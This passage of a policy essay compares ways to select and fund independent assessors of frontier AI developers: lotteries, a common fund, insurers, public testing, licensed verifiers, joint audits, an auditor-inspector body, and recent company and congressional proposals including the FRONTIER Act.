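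Scholl points out that random assignment removes the incentive to compete, since an assessor that is sure of its share of the work has little reason to invent better tests. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would assign rating agencies to new securities. The final law ordered a study instead, and the SEC never adopted the idea.

Assessors could still compete for a place on the list, or for better pay, without competing for the developer's favour. For example, the regulator could give every assessor a model with planted faults and pay more to those that find more. Gujarat's accuracy bonus was similar. Such a test would only partly answer Scholl's point, because it would reward skill at finding only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant.

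### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a single fund. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set the qualifications for assessors, approve their methods, and select and pay them. It would also move assessors to a different developer after a set period and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

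At the time, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have owed between about $10 million and $50 million. Even five companies at the low end would together have paid nearly $50 million a year. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an audit at their second assurance level at a million dollars or more, so the fund could have paid for many of them. But a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company would owe little, because it has little capital spending of its own. A levy on all computing costs, rented or owned, would be fairer.

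The fund ends direct payment from developer to assessor. It also takes away the developer's choice of assessor, which probably matters more. One concern is who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start it with money from its founding members. If contributions are voluntary, the companies could jointly threaten to stop paying when the assessors become too strict. An independent administrator would help, and the Forum's AI Safety Fund had one at first, the Meridian Institute. A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the PCAOB, would be much better.

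A fund could reduce concentration by paying new assessors to get started, but it would also become the field's dominant customer. If its staff preferred one way of testing for deception, every assessor that wanted work would learn to test that way, and they would all miss the same things. Reserving part of the money for assessors with different methods would lower that risk but make audits somewhat harder to compare.

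Brundage and colleagues also list funding pools run by regulators, levies run by an industry body, and mixtures of sources. They recommend none of these because there is little evidence on which works best, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

### Insurers, customers and donors

An insurer that covers a developer against lawsuits loses money if it underestimates the risk. It could therefore hire an assessor before setting the premium, read the full report, and charge more or refuse cover if the findings were bad. Brundage and colleagues think this gives insurers a strong reason to want the truth. Koivula and Tlaie hope lower premiums would persuade developers to accept frequent assessments.

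An insurer's incentive to pay for testing stops at the policy's limit. If a policy covers up to $500 million and a disaster causes $50 billion of harm, the insurer bears 1% of the loss and has little reason to pay for tests aimed at the other 99%. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI's risks are more global and systemic than those of cars, and say the scheme needs robust liability laws to work. Even with such laws, insurers would be better at motivating assessments of ordinary harms than of catastrophic ones. An insurer competing for a large developer's business might also accept a thin report to win the contract. If only a few insurers enter the market and all use the same assessor, concentration also rises.

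Customers could pay for assessments instead. A group of hospitals might commission an assessment of a model they all want to use, choose the assessor together and share the report. They would probably want a strict assessor, since the model's faults would affect them. But a hospital outside the group would benefit from the findings without paying, so each hospital has a reason to wait for others to pay. Requiring regulated hospitals and banks to use only models with a customer-funded assessment would solve that problem, but it would not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

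Donors already pay for METR's risk assessments. Philanthropy is the quickest of these designs to set up because it needs no law and no agreement among rivals. It also removes the fee, but the developer can still refuse access, and the donors may have stakes of their own. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. METR's $71 million suggests that money is not scarce for the best-known charity, but it is little evidence that a new assessor unknown to foundations could raise enough. If a few foundations favour the same few names, philanthropy concentrates signing authority. Donors who want to prevent that could fund second assessors in subjects that have only one.

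### The government as assessor

A public body could do the assessments itself. A legislature would fund the body through taxes or fees, the law would require developers to open their systems to it, and no developer could dismiss it. Stein and colleagues studied nine American and European auditing regimes to see when governments do this. In aviation, public bodies help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies oversee only the auditors. Governments were more involved in industries with few companies, and where mistakes could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive.

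Frontier AI fits that description well. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and that private firms handle most audits of governance and security. They note that their case studies describe who audits what but do not measure whether public auditors find more faults. The evidence therefore shows that this arrangement is common where the dangers are similar, but not that it works better.

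*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's policy blueprint of the same name, argues that a government could assess frontier developers itself. Governments usually license private assessors because there is too much work for officials, but there are only about five frontier developers. A government that did the work itself could perhaps start sooner, and would be easier to keep independent than private assessors.

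This design gives the most independence from developers but also the most concentration. If one institute does every biological test, every audit that relies on those tests shares its blind spots. The institute also answers to ministers, who may want a national champion to do well. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, and Khan thinks the American testing institute's main difficulty would be matching industry pay, rather than buying computing power. She also expects a revolving door, since most people able to do the work have worked for developers.

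Britain's AISI shows that a government can at least partly overcome the staffing problem. Brundage and colleagues report that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In principle, a simple remedy for the concentration problem is to let private assessors test the same models and publish where they disagree with the government.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed a more sweeping version, which is a framework and not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a new federal authority, funded by fees on AI companies, that would manage testing and require approval before high-risk systems are released.

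### Licensed verifiers and the credit-rating objection

Licensing competing private regulators is a middle option between private choice and public testing. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes how this would work. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptably low chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete on method and price. The government revokes the licence of any regulator that fails. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a similar model in which "independent verification organisations" examine AI systems with their own tools.

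Licensing is attractive because it is fast, since officials would only have to say how safe a system should be and specialists would work out how to test it. Licensing can also remove incompetent assessors and ban ties between assessors and developers. It should reduce concentration if the government issues many licences, though strict requirements might leave only two or three licence holders.

Scholl objects that the government certified the credit rating agencies too, and banks still found lenient ones. A verifier whose client can leave will aim for the minimum the law allows and compete on speed and price. Scholl also notes that Hadfield and Clark's version would let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties short of dropping the client, while Fathom's would not. Under Fathom's version, a verifier could seriously punish a client only by dropping it, and would then lose the income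 from that client.

A verifier could lose its licence for being lenient, which is a heavier penalty than the rating agencies faced, but that threat works only if somebody discovers the leniency. Fathom concedes that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary verification "more naturally" than the compulsory kind it wants for catastrophic risks. That comes close to accepting Scholl's argument for catastrophic risks, where it matters most. The sensible approach is to license many verifiers, let them compete for companies' business on ordinary risks, and assign them to companies for catastrophic ones.

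### Two signatories on each report

France has required two auditors for listed companies since 1966. Shareholders appoint both, and the company pays them. The firms divide the work, review each other's part, and sign a single report for which each is responsible.

Having two auditors should make pressure less effective, because a company that wants a favourable opinion must persuade both. It also gives smaller firms large clients, and supporters credit it with helping Mazars, a French firm, grow into a rival to the Big Four. If one auditor collapses, the other already knows the company, so the client would not be left with no auditor and two weeks to find one, as BF Borgers' clients were.

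The measured results are less encouraging. *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) found that French companies with one Big Four auditor showed fewer signs of inflated earnings than those with none, and companies with two showed fewer still. All of these companies had two auditors, so the study doesn't show that two are better than one. *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?* (André, Broye and colleagues, 2016) compared France with Britain and Italy, where one auditor is enough, and found that French companies paid more, with no sign of better audits. Denmark dropped its two-auditor rule in 2005, and *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) found that joint audits there had cost more without a detectable gain in quality.

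Deng, Lu and colleagues offer a possible explanation in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (2014), a theoretical paper. When a large firm shares the work with a small one, each may rely on the other to do the checking. The company can also side with whichever firm is more agreeable. In France the company being audited chooses and pays both firms, so the second signature adds a reviewer without changing either firm's incentives. The French evidence is therefore a reason to doubt that requiring two signatories helps when the company chooses both, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone else chose them.

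### Five developers and six assessors

An example shows the demands these designs would place on assessors. Suppose five developers each publish a risk report every six months, as Anthropic's framework recommends, and an outside assessor must examine each report, for a total of ten assessments a year. There are six qualified assessors, A to F, each with one team of six people. An assessment occupies a team for four months, as in Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, so each assessor can complete three a year and all six can complete 18.

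Suppose also that B is lenient and passes 70% of faulty systems, while the other five each pass 20%. All six each pass 95% of sound systems, and their errors are independent.

Under free choice, three developers might hire A and two might hire B. Under the lottery, each developer draws a different assessor for the year. With two signatories, each developer draws two assessors, and a system passes only if both approve it.

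| | Free choice | Lottery | Lottery, two signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments needed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Carried by A to F | 6, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 each for five, 0 for one | 4 each for four, 2 each for two |
| HHI | 5,200 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Effective number of signatories | 1.9 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Chance that a faulty system passes | 70% if its developer picks B | 28% | 7% |
| Chance that a sound system passes | 95% | 95% | 90% |

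Under free choice, assessors run short of staff sooner than under the other methods, even though the field as a whole has plenty. A has twice the work it can handle and B has a third too much, while four teams have none. A would have to rush, delay its reports or hire people from the idle teams, which might then close.

The lottery needs only 10 of the 18 available places. One assessor gets no work that year, and the regulator would have to pay it a retainer to have six assessors in the next draw. The larger gain is in the fifth row, where the chance that a faulty system passes falls from 70% to 28% simply because its developer can't choose B.

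Adding a second signatory cuts that chance to 7% but fails twice as many sound systems. It also needs 20 places when there are only 18. If all the errors came from a blind spot that the assessors shared, the second signature would help far less and have the same drawbacks.

The shortage is worse in some subjects. Suppose only A and C employ people who can judge evidence on biological weapons, and those people need two months for the biology chapter of each report. If each chapter needs one signature, A and C would each do five chapters a year, which would take ten months. If each needs two, both would have to do all ten, which would take 20 months. There would also be no one else to draw, so A and C would sign every time, and if either withdrew, no report could get its second signature. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people, including those in government institutes, do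 dedicated work on assessing frontier AI. That is enough people for 20 assessments, but few of them are biologists.

To save staff time, the second signatory could review the first one's evidence without repeating the tests. If a review took a quarter as long as a full assessment, ten assessments and ten reviews would take 25 of the six teams' 36 person-years. A reviewer might well notice bad reasoning or undue pressure, but would miss whatever the tests had missed. For biology, a government laboratory that ran its own tests would be a better second signatory.

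### An inspector for the assessors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have final approval of its standards, and the body could revoke an assessor's accreditation. In practice, a levy on developers would fund it. Its inspectors would choose finished assessments, read the assessor's unredacted files, repeat some of the tests and publish what they found. The developer would still choose its assessor unless another reform changed that.

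An inspector who re-checks assessments makes leniency riskier for the assessor but doesn't reduce the reward for it. Inspection would suit AI in one respect, because there are so few assessments to check. If the inspector re-checked a fifth of the assessments in the example, as the engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat, that would be two a year.

However, the inspector would need the same scarce specialists as the assessors, and each developer would have to trust one more organisation with its secrets. Strict inspection could also drive weak assessors out of a field that has only six. These are reasons to start with a small staff, perhaps on loan from government institutes, and to let the inspector order improvements before it removes any assessor. An inspector would still be worth having, since a lottery also depends on somebody keeping bad assessors off the list.

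### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Fathom have proposed

Anthropic and OpenAI published plans for American legislators in June 2026, and Fathom compared them with its own. All three have an interest in the result, because the companies are proposing rules for their own auditors and Fathom is promoting its model.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Fathom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who retains the assessor | Developer engages at least one; random assignment possible when stakes are high | Developer hires an auditor every year; certified organisations also make periodic technical assessments | Developers use licensed organisations; one or several is an open question |
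| Who pays | Government funding or an industry pool suggested | Not specified, beyond government grants to help assessors grow | Not specified, but wants assessors to be financially independent |
| What the assessor sees | Unredacted risk reports and system cards, and the most capable models | Records of compliance; measurements of risk and safeguards | The models themselves, tested with its own methods |
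| What force a finding has | An agency could fine the developer or stop it releasing more models, perhaps only through a court | A government institute recommends changes but cannot block release | Some mechanism must exist to stop a dangerous release |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test the most capable models before release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them, but could release the model regardless. It could also release the model if the government missed its deadline. Khan observes that this would make the rule weakest when officials were busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI has reason to worry about delay, because a slow agency could hold up useful products for months, but an extension with a fixed end would address that too.

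Fathom criticises OpenAI's plan because developers would hire their own auditors. The criticism is fair for the yearly audit, but OpenAI also wants periodic assessments by government-certified organisations. Anthropic's plan also begins with the developer engaging its own evaluator, so the two companies are closer on this point than Fathom suggests. Anthropic goes further by letting evaluators publish their disagreements and by proposing ways to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

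Who picks the assessor also matters more when the assessor's finding limits what a regulator can do. One option in Anthropic's framework would forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk. It could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The aim is to stop officials from abusing their power. But if the paperwork was in order and a lenient evaluator found no significant risk, the agency could do nothing, even if its own scientists disagreed. Under that option, a developer should therefore not choose its own evaluator.

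The sponsors of the Great American AI Act draft introduced a successor in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Department of Commerce would license and oversee verification organisations. Each very large developer would have to retain one of these organisations to judge whether its precautions keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that this duty covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue that spent at least $10 billion on development over three years. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, reports that the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model. The bill would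 also override state laws that impose new duties on auditing, so it could displace Illinois's law.

OpenAI has moved towards this position. In September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported parts of the bill at a roundtable with lawmakers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had not previously backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. A week earlier, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) had announced that OpenAI supported California's two auditor laws but would prefer federal rules. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that California's governor has brought forward some of those laws' deadlines by about a year. He has also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether developers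 should have to accept embedded assessors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Who licenses the auditors and who pays them were still open questions in Washington in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let each developer retain a licensed verifier "of its choice", which is a poor way to select auditors because the same arrangement failed with credit ratings. The bill covers so few companies that an official could quickly assign their verifiers instead.
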